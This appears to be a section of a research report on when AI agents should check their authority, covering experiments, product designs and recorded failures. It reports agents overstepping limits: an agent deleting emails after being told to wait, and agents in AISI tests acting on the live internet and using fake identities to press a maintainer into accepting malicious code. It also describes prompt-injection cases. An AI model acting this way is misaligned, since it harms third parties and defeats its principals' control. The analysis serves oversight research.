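An earlier study, *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap for dangerous actions. It used 328 recordings of agents doing something risky and made three tests from each. In the first, a model read a short description, such as an agent deleting files without checking whether they mattered, and said whether this was risky. In the second, it judged the full recording. In the third, it took over the task just before the risky step.

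Tang and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to give the agent safety instructions. The second was to check each proposed action before the agent carried it out. One call summarized the situation in general terms, then a separate call to the agent's own model reviewed the action and sent back criticism if it found a risk.

| Model | Recognized the risk in a description | Recognized it in the recording | Acted safely | Acted safely with instructions | Acted safely with separate review |
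|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The first three columns exaggerate the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100% on both recognition tests. The scores for acting are low partly because the researchers kept only situations in which some agent had already gone wrong. The models are also old, and the test was more about risk than authority, although the reviewer did look for risky actions the user hadn't confirmed.

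Comparing the remedies is more informative, because Tang and colleagues tested them on the same cases. For three of the four models in the table, instructions at the start improved results by more than half as much as the separate review did. The review did better, which suggests that a model checks an action more reliably when checking is its only job. This doesn't show that the best time to check is just before the action, because the review also added a summary, criticism and another attempt, and Tang and colleagues didn't test the same reviewer on a plan.

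### Whether the judgment controls the action

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked inside three open models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2, to find out why judgment and action come apart. In each of 60 test scenarios, the model could technically take an action that the stated policy forbade. The researchers asked whether the action should be allowed or blocked. Separately, they measured how strongly the model preferred it to the alternatives:

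*m* = ℓ(*t*) − log Σ exp ℓ(*a*).

Here *t* is the forbidden action, the sum runs over the alternatives *a*, and ℓ is the length-adjusted log probability that the model gives an action. A higher *m* means a stronger preference for the forbidden action. Qwen correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it in 16 of the 60 scenarios, Mistral in 35 and Gemma in all 60. These are preferences between listed options, and no agent carried out any action.

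Chen and colleagues found evidence against one possible explanation, that the model loses track of the policy by the time it chooses an action. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether an action was permitted, using the model's internal state while it was judging the action. When they applied the classifier to the model's internal state as it chose an action, it still separated permitted from forbidden actions well above chance in all three models, so the information was still there.

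They next changed the model's internal state directly. A change that pushed its judgment strongly towards "block" hardly affected its choice of action. At the main test strength, this change had only 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on that choice as a change designed to influence actions. The judgment and the choice seem to depend largely on different parts of the internal state.

When the researchers wrote the verdict "BLOCK" instead of "ALLOW" in the prompt just before the model chose, all three models shifted clearly away from the forbidden action. The shift was at least nine times as large as any effect of the internal push in the same experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that the written verdict acts as a new input to the choice, while the internal state that produced the verdict doesn't carry over in the same way.

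If that holds for larger models, a check may do little unless the model writes down its conclusion, which could then influence everything that follows. A written conclusion would also be easier to forge. The email that told ChatGPT it had "full authorization" put a false verdict where the model would read it. The experiment is limited because the researchers wrote the verdict themselves, and their averages don't show how often it reversed the model's choice.

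### Settling authority before planning

Some designs are meant to settle a model's authority before it starts work. Li and colleagues' *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) proposes embedding authorization in the language model itself. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* lists this proposal among designs that bind instructions to an authorized scope.

A simpler method is to write the limits in a file that the agent reads with the project. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested such a file on four coding agents and compared it with a software gate. One agent, OpenCode, found an access token during its work. Without the file, the token reached the service in all five runs. With the file, the agent tried to send the token once in five runs, and the gate blocked the attempt.

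The file therefore seems to have changed what the agent tried to do, but it couldn't stop the remaining attempt. It also lowered one agent's score on hidden tests of its code by a third, while the other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. The agents rarely tried to cross the boundaries, and each boundary had only 15 runs, so there is too little data for a statistical conclusion. The comparison also changes timing and enforcement at once, because the model interprets the file at the start and software enforces the gate when the agent acts.

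An agent could also write its own limits. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 realistic terminal tasks and asked them to write a permission policy for each, listing the files they would need to read, write or execute. People had reviewed the correct permissions, and programs tested whether each policy allowed the task to succeed and whether it allowed an attack to succeed.

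When a model sets its own permissions for a task, it can leave out ones the task needs or include ones it doesn't. Yan and colleagues found that frontier models often made both errors at once. A general instruction to loosen or tighten their policies may therefore not fix the problem, since loosening addresses only the first error and tightening only the second. In the report task, an assistant making both errors might give itself access to the whole address book but leave out the in-house analysis tool.

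More reasoning made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, whether that was granting too much or too little. Together with AuthorizationBench's nearly equal rates at low and high effort, this is fairly good evidence that extra thinking alone doesn't give a model a better sense of its authority.

Splitting the job into two stages worked better. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists everything it might need. It then checks whether the task requires each entry and how sensitive that entry is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

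The first step amounts to planning, so the result supports checking the plan more than checking when the task arrives. The agent also writes its own grant of authority, so a principal who wants to limit the agent must still approve the policy or set an upper limit on it. Systems in which a separate model writes the policy from the user's request partly avoid this problem.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trains a model with reinforcement learning to take only the privileges a task needs. It also describes FORTIS, a benchmark that tests whether models pick the least powerful skill that would do the job. Tests of ten frontier models on FORTIS, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed substantial over-privilege.

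*SudoBench* (2026) tests how models use information about who may do what. Its results support having software enforce any refusal that a program can check. They also show that training has to reduce the models' failures on authorized requests, because blocking more actions can't fix those failures.

### Moving only the check

These studies don't show whether the same model would prevent more overreach by checking its authority before planning or before acting, because none of them keeps the checker fixed and changes only its position. Pochampally changes the prompt and the response format along with the task. Tang and colleagues add a reviewer at one position, and Chen and colleagues change the content of a verdict but always place it just before the action.

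To test the effect of timing directly, researchers could ask one model the same question about its authority at randomly assigned points in the same tasks, with the same format and the same consequences for a "no". They could then count how often the model exceeds its authority, leaves a task unfinished or reveals information.

Even that test would change what the model knows when it answers. In the report task, a model that checks before opening the documents hasn't seen the line about Bob, while one that checks before sending the email has. To separate the effects of timing and information, some runs would have to give the early checker the documents too, or hide them from the late one.

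## Experiments with people who set rules in advance or approve actions one by one

The authority comes from the principal, whatever does the checking. The principal can state it before the work starts, as a rule or an agreed plan, or decide during the work when the agent asks. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they used both approaches. The developers set controls in advance and planned with the agent, but they also watched it work and reviewed the results.

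Experiments, unlike interviews, can show whether setting rules in advance or approving actions one by one stops more overreach. However, most of them change what people see and decide along with the timing.

### Four rules for a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared rules set in advance with approval at run time. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, with a morning of email, an afternoon trip to the airport and an evening of finishing travel plans. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond those goals.

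One group approved or denied every action. In the second, a language model allowed some actions and asked the participant about the rest. The third group set four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

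| | Approved every action | Model chose when to ask | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the group that set rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved actions one by one (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference between the advance-rules group and the model-assisted group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Completion of required actions was high in all three groups, including 94.1% in the group that approved actions one by one and 96.9% in the model-assisted group.

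The final sample wasn't fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra people for the advance-rules group only. But the initial sample of 94 people gave a similar result. In that sample, advance rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approval at run time (interval 9.8 to 40.2), though only 16 people had set rules.

### Rules that postpone the decision

The obvious reading is that people protect themselves better at run time. However, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions in the advance-rules group also happened at run time. This is what happened to the group's 245 overreach actions:

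| Rule that applied | Actions | Carried out | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

The "allow" and "never" rules, which settled the matter in advance, blocked 31 of 46 actions (67%), slightly better than the group that approved everything. The "ask" rules blocked only 33%. People chose their own rules, so this doesn't show that forcing everyone to choose "allow" or "never" would help. The "never" rules also blocked 11 required actions.

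It's harder to explain why people with advance rules said yes so often when the assistant asked. Their "never" rules may have removed requests they would have refused, but that can't fully explain it. Even if all 46 automatic decisions had been refusals, this group would have approved 54% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. Having fewer prompts doesn't explain it either, since the model-assisted group had about as few and approved 46%. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that the rules were already protecting them, but Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons.

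Broad categories are part of the problem, because a single spending rule has to cover both the airport ride and the lounge pass. But only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private data, even though every action involving it was overreach, so the rule would have blocked nothing legitimate. People setting the rule didn't know in advance which requests it would cover.

The study also counts an action as overreach if the day's goals didn't call for it, even when the participant approved it. Outside an experiment, the user's approval would normally give the assistant the authority it lacked. Some approvals may have been sensible, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone accepted. More worryingly, participants also approved actions that they had said, before the simulated day, the assistant should never take. When 56 such actions came up for approval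 under an "ask" rule, people approved 24. They may have been more relaxed because no real money or private data was at risk.

In the model-assisted group, the model flagged all seven overreach actions and three required ones, and people then approved nearly half of the overreach. An agent that asks real people for permission may therefore get approval much more often than one that asks AuthorizationBench's simulated principal.

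### Editing the plan or approving each step

Yan's three groups differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of timing. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, varied people's involvement in the plan and in the actions separately. They gave 248 people an assistant for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan before it started, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some neither. These are the shares of tasks with a correct result:

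| | Assistant acted alone | Person approved or corrected each action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan left as written | 54% | 53% |
| Person could edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

The overall differences weren't statistically significant, but in individual tasks the two kinds of involvement fixed different errors. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the assistant could carry out only one action per step. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, even when they approved each action. With editing, 10% to 13% of people succeeded. An approval prompt shows the action the agent proposes, so it's easy to miss one it has left out.

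In a travel task, the plan was correct, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Editing the plan didn't help because the error came after planning. In an alarm-setting task, the plan was also correct, and people who edited it without supervising the actions lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%.

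People also judged plans poorly. For the three tasks that began with a flawed plan, their trust matched the plan's quality in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and the group. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, so the success rates are out of date. The study tested whether people could correct mistakes but didn't test whether they could recognize a lack of authority. An unauthorized outside analysis service in a plan might be easier to spot than a badly divided step, or it might look just as plausible.

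A newer study, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer advantage for plans. It tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites with 48 participants, which differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and how closely the user was involved. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equally strong improvement in people's ability to stop such actions once they could see them. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognized that they needed to make a judgment.

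This suggests that reviewing a plan helps mainly by changing what the agent tries to do. It doesn't seem to make people much better at catching a bad action later, and it might make them less careful. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a planning tool for coding agents, describes people who saved effort when reviewing code by treating the plan as a stand-in for the agent's work and assuming that the agent had followed it. It also notes that engineers using another system approved 82% of its plans, though this doesn't show how carefully they read the plans.

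An agent can also abandon a plan after the user has approved it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends keeping the agreed boundaries when the plan changes. An approved plan could then limit the agent even if the user never looked at it again.

### How often to interrupt

Reviewing every step takes a lot of time, but someone who checks only at the end may find that the agent went wrong at the start. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use existing agents. After a task, people checked the result. If it was wrong, they usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

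Their model chooses the stopping points that minimize the expected time for all this. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the agent will next stop after step *j*. Let *c* be the time to confirm a result, *d* the time to inspect one step and *r* the time to redo one step. With equal times for every step, the expected remaining time is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + P(no error) · *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) · [(*m* − *i*)*d* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *V*(*m* − 1)].

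The sum runs over the steps *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and *V*(*i*) is the smallest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all choices of *j*. At the end of the task, *V* is zero. The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps. It also leaves out the time to explain a correction, which doesn't affect the best schedule.

For example, suppose two steps remain and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 10 and redoing one takes 50. If the agent stops after a single step, the expected time *E* satisfies

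*E* = 10 + 0.2(10 + 50 + *E*), so *E* = 27.5.

Checking after both steps in turn therefore takes 55 seconds. With only one check at the end, the first error falls on the first step with probability 0.2 and on the second with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The expected time *B* satisfies

*B* = 10 + 0.2(10 + 100 + *B*) + 0.16(20 + 50 + 27.5), so *B* = 59.5.

Checking after each step is faster here. If the agent could redo a step in 10 seconds, a single check at the end would be faster, taking 29.5 seconds in total instead of 35 with two checks.

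Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person worked both with checks at points the model chose and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early in the task and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

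These savings apply to tasks that go wrong, because both trials in each comparison contained an error. Based on the study's accuracy figures, about a third of tasks of this kind would have no error, and extra checks could only slow those down.

Using the same schedule to check authority would be a mistake. The user confirms steps that the agent has already taken, which works for an image the agent can edit again but not for an email it has sent. The model is also about whether the work is correct, and an agent can correctly carry out an action that nobody authorized. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is.

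### What the person sees at the moment of approval

Even a check just before an action can fail if the prompt shows only that action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

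The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
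| Those details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last interface would display a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. It would link the statement to the underlying events, and the reviewer would decide whether sending the attachment breaks the user's restriction.

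All four groups made their decisions at the same point, so timing can't explain why one group approved less than half as many unsafe requests as another. Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. It is uncertain whether organizing those facts helped further. After adjustment, the consequence display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

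The display looked most useful in 12-step workflows, where people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests, versus 20 of 60 with the log. When the violation depended on several earlier steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, perhaps because one sentence couldn't convey the whole chain. These subgroups are small and overlap. Unsafe requests would also be much rarer in real use than in the experiment, where they made up half the total, so people might get into the habit of clicking "approve".

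The software behind the display can also block actions on its own. It records which files the agent used to make each new file, much as FIDES combines labels, and checks that record against the user's restriction. In tests with two small open models, blocking reduced the number of runs with an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also finished four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs with blocking on. When software can test a restriction, it may be better to ask people only about the cases it can't resolve.

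Other studies found that giving people access to evidence doesn't ensure that they catch errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 cases in which people supervised a coding agent whose work had a defect that wasn't obvious. In 65 of them, people did at least one check beyond the required one, but many of these checks had little to do with the defect. Some people saw evidence that revealed the defect and still missed it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

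### Regretting an action the user requested

People often want to approve an action even if they aren't especially good at judging it. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer-science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five tasks: finding a payment deadline, writing and sending an email to a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking which files to submit for an assignment.

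For the email task, students rated their trust in the agent at 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their wish for it to ask first at 4.65. For the other tasks, trust was between 3.80 and 3.95, and the wish for approval was between 2.40 and 2.85. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning regret that the agent acted beyond what the user would have authorized, even if it did the job well.

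High stakes alone didn't produce this reaction, because the assignment check had the highest stakes and students rated it much like the harmless tasks. In that check, the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it, whereas the email reached another person and couldn't be recalled. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two features of the email. Students also rated the agent's success lowest on the email task, at 3.70, so disappointment with the text may have contributed. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with an agent that sent emails without a preview.

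One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for someone to review the text. The student had authorized sending the email before the text existed. An early check would have found that the agent had permission, and a mail rule that checked the recipient against that permission would have let the message through. To meet the student's expectation, the agent would have had to treat the instruction to send as permission only to prepare the message, then ask for approval of the exact text.

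Similarly, 31 of Yan's 35 participants chose "ask" for sending or publishing information. When the assistant then asked those 31 whether it could post publicly that they were traveling, which nobody had requested, 15 said yes.

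## Deployed agents: product designs and recorded failures

Companies that sell agents have to decide when an agent stops to ask, and their default settings make that decision for every user who never changes them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of how their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, handle this. Both products check at several points:

| Position | Claude Code | Codex |
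|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | Permission rules and a list of trusted services | A sandbox, which limits where the agent can write and whether it can use the network |
| On the plan | The user can approve or reject a proposed plan | The user can keep the agent in read-only mode while it plans |
| Before an action | A prompt to the user or an automatic classifier | A prompt or an automatic reviewer, mainly for actions that leave the sandbox |

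The checks in the last row run between the model's tool call and its execution, which is also where the Open Agent Passport puts its hook. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar combination for always-on agents outside coding, with rules that the user sets in advance and a separate check before the agent acts.

### Why Claude Code asks less often

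Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

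A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are harmless. OpenAI reports that the automatic reviewer in Codex, which can't get tired, approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. A high rate among people would be worrying only if they also approved the rare dangerous request.

Anthropic tested how well people review permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

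The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer working on their own code. Still, the result fits the worry that people click through prompts when danger is rare. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw requests of which half were unsafe, and they caught a much larger share of the unsafe ones.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They evidently pay more attention to plans. But they may reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a plan that exceeded the agent's authority.

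### What the classifier reads and what it misses

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit its current project without further checks. Most other actions, including shell commands and web fetches, go to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to allow each one. The classifier's fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

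The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the results of tool calls because hostile text gets in through them. The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

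Anthropic also tried a version that received only the tool calls. It let through the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A check just before an action therefore still needs a record of what the principal authorized at the start.

These are the error rates that Anthropic reports:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
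| Dangerous actions allowed, from 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant here but the least certain. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For instance, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Checking at a different point wouldn't fix that, because the classifier already had the exact command and request but failed to compare them correctly. Most of Santos-Grueiro's advisories involved the same problem.

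Anthropic also runs the classifier when one agent hands work to another. The second agent receives the first one's instruction as if it came from the user, so anything in it looks authorized. At the handoff, the classifier can still compare the instruction with the user's real request.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back to asking the user. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped it, and the user decided what to do. An early check would probably have missed this, because the agent only turned to the public site after the upload failed.

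Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, so the difference could partly reflect the kind of work.

Codex's reviewer receives more of the conversation than Anthropic's classifier does. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the agent's updates to the user and relevant tool outputs among the reviewer's inputs. The reviewer can therefore check where a job number came from, but it can also be exposed to hostile text in a tool output.

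A prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned is weak evidence about what a reviewer should read, because the models differed so much without one. With no permission checks, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against three Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. No attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but there were very few successful attacks for it to prevent. Codex's reviewer cut the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol by about two-thirds, to 5.83%.

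### An agreed scope and a sandbox

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, requires the assistant and the user to share a "scope of autonomy", which this report calls a grant. The scope sets which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause. If the task turns out not to fit the scope, the assistant must ask for a wider one, even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest.

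In one example, a user tells the assistant to plan a business trip to London and book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant restates the job with limits the user never mentioned, including a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks if they are right. This early check produces a specific rule. The source of this example also warns against a scope so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, since that teaches people to confirm everything.

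The rule recommends writing the scope as a structured record, with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time, so that the platform can enforce it. Every scope must also have a time limit, and any agents the assistant delegates to must follow the same scope. The rule describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow it.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system by default lets Codex write only within the current project and blocks its network access. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask for approval, for example to edit a file elsewhere or go online. The user can send those requests to the automatic reviewer instead. If the reviewer crashes or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

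OpenAI gives the review to a separate agent because the main agent is optimized to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether an action should cross the boundary.

The sandbox limits where the agent can act, whereas a scope of autonomy also covers what it is trying to do. Suppose a user asks Codex to fix one function and it rewrites three others in the same folder. That could easily be overreach, but it happens inside the sandbox, so neither the user nor the reviewer gets a request. The user would have to find the changes afterwards. (Codex does keep the folder with the project's version history read-only by default, which makes such changes easier to undo.)

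An early limit can also control what the agent learns. The cloud version of Codex makes passwords and other secrets available while it sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts. The agent therefore can't reveal those secrets, even if a document it reads later contains instructions to do so.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the editions and found them similar overall. One change lets users explicitly override the section on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. In the 2025 edition, that section gave the example of a user asking the assistant to delete old promotional emails. It recommended that the assistant offer to archive them instead, so that the user can recover them if something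 goes wrong.

### An instruction that dropped out of memory

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using an agent called OpenClaw to manage email. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from Yue's main inbox.

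In a post on X, reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, Yue described trying to stop the agent from a phone, failing, and running to the computer that hosted it. According to AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*, Yue's explanation was that context compaction caused the agent to lose the instruction to wait. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, which in this case apparently left out the instruction.

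The only check on deletion that Yue described was the agent's own reading of that instruction. It was nominally an action check, because it required a yes before anything happened to an email. Moving it would have made no difference, because even just before each deletion, the agent would have consulted a context that no longer contained the rule. The setup lacked a check outside the model, such as a mail connection that allowed reading but not deleting, or software that held every deletion until Yue approved it.

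The case shows a danger in establishing authority once and then carrying it only in the agent's context. Saltzer and Schroeder worried that a remembered permission would go stale, but here the authority hadn't changed and the agent lost track of its limit. If software requires a recorded "yes" before it deletes anything, losing the record stops the deletions. But when the agent can already delete and the only restriction is a sentence in its context, the restriction disappears with the sentence, and the agent has no way to notice that anything is missing.

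Weeks of good behavior on the test inbox provided little reassurance, because a small inbox may never fill the context enough to trigger compaction. A second model that checked each action against the user's messages would help only if it had the original messages rather than the same summary. OpenAI's *Model Spec* warns that ChatGPT, too, may cut off the start of a very long conversation without the user realizing it, which is a good reason to keep the scope of the agent's authority in a separate record.

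Yue's attempts to stop the agent had a similar problem. Withdrawing authority by message works only if the agent reads the message and obeys it, while a switch that cuts off the agent's access to the mailbox works even if it does neither.

This is one person's account, and the stated cause is Yue's own diagnosis. The agent might instead have ignored an instruction it still had, though the models in DelegationBench rarely did that when the rule was explicit and the case was short. The incident shows that an agent can delete email after its principal told it to wait, but we can't infer from it how often that happens, because people whose agents waited as instructed had little reason to post about it.

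### Open access to the internet

In the second case, the agents overstepped a limit that nobody had stated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran seven models as agents on simulated computer networks in July 2026. The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

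AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The maintainer's review was also an action check, although it was the victim's safeguard rather than AISI's.

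AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so the agents could download tools, and had switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. No one had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, because AISI hadn't thought models trained to behave well clearly needed that instruction.

Running the check at a different time without changing what it compared would have achieved little. An early check would have passed because the task was legitimate and the agent had permission to use the internet. A check of the initial plan would probably have passed too, since an agent is unlikely to plan to use fake identities before the obvious approaches have failed. A check before each action would have passed every time if it tested only whether the agent was allowed to go online.

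Narrower permissions would have given a later check specific limits to enforce. Even a list of permitted websites might have been too crude, because an agent may need to download tools from the same site where it could post malicious code, so the rule would have to distinguish downloading from posting. AISI is now tightening the early limit with finer network controls and adding an action check through live monitoring that can block actions outside the scope of a test.

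The agents' own judgment was a weak safeguard for another reason. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. These agents should have stopped or asked for wider authority, but they didn't. Some agents also went outside the scope when they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real. An agent that believes a maintainer is part of the exercise may check its authority and conclude that it is allowed to deceive the maintainer.

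Unlike Yue's post, AISI's report includes the runs in which nothing went wrong, so readers can calculate a rate. Mythos 5 was used in 43 runs, including nine of the ten in which something did go wrong, a rate of about 21%. That rate describes one model on two hard and sometimes faulty challenges with its usual filters off. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. AISI enabled internet access for the whole exercise, so the report has no evidence of what the same agents would have done if they could download tools but not post.
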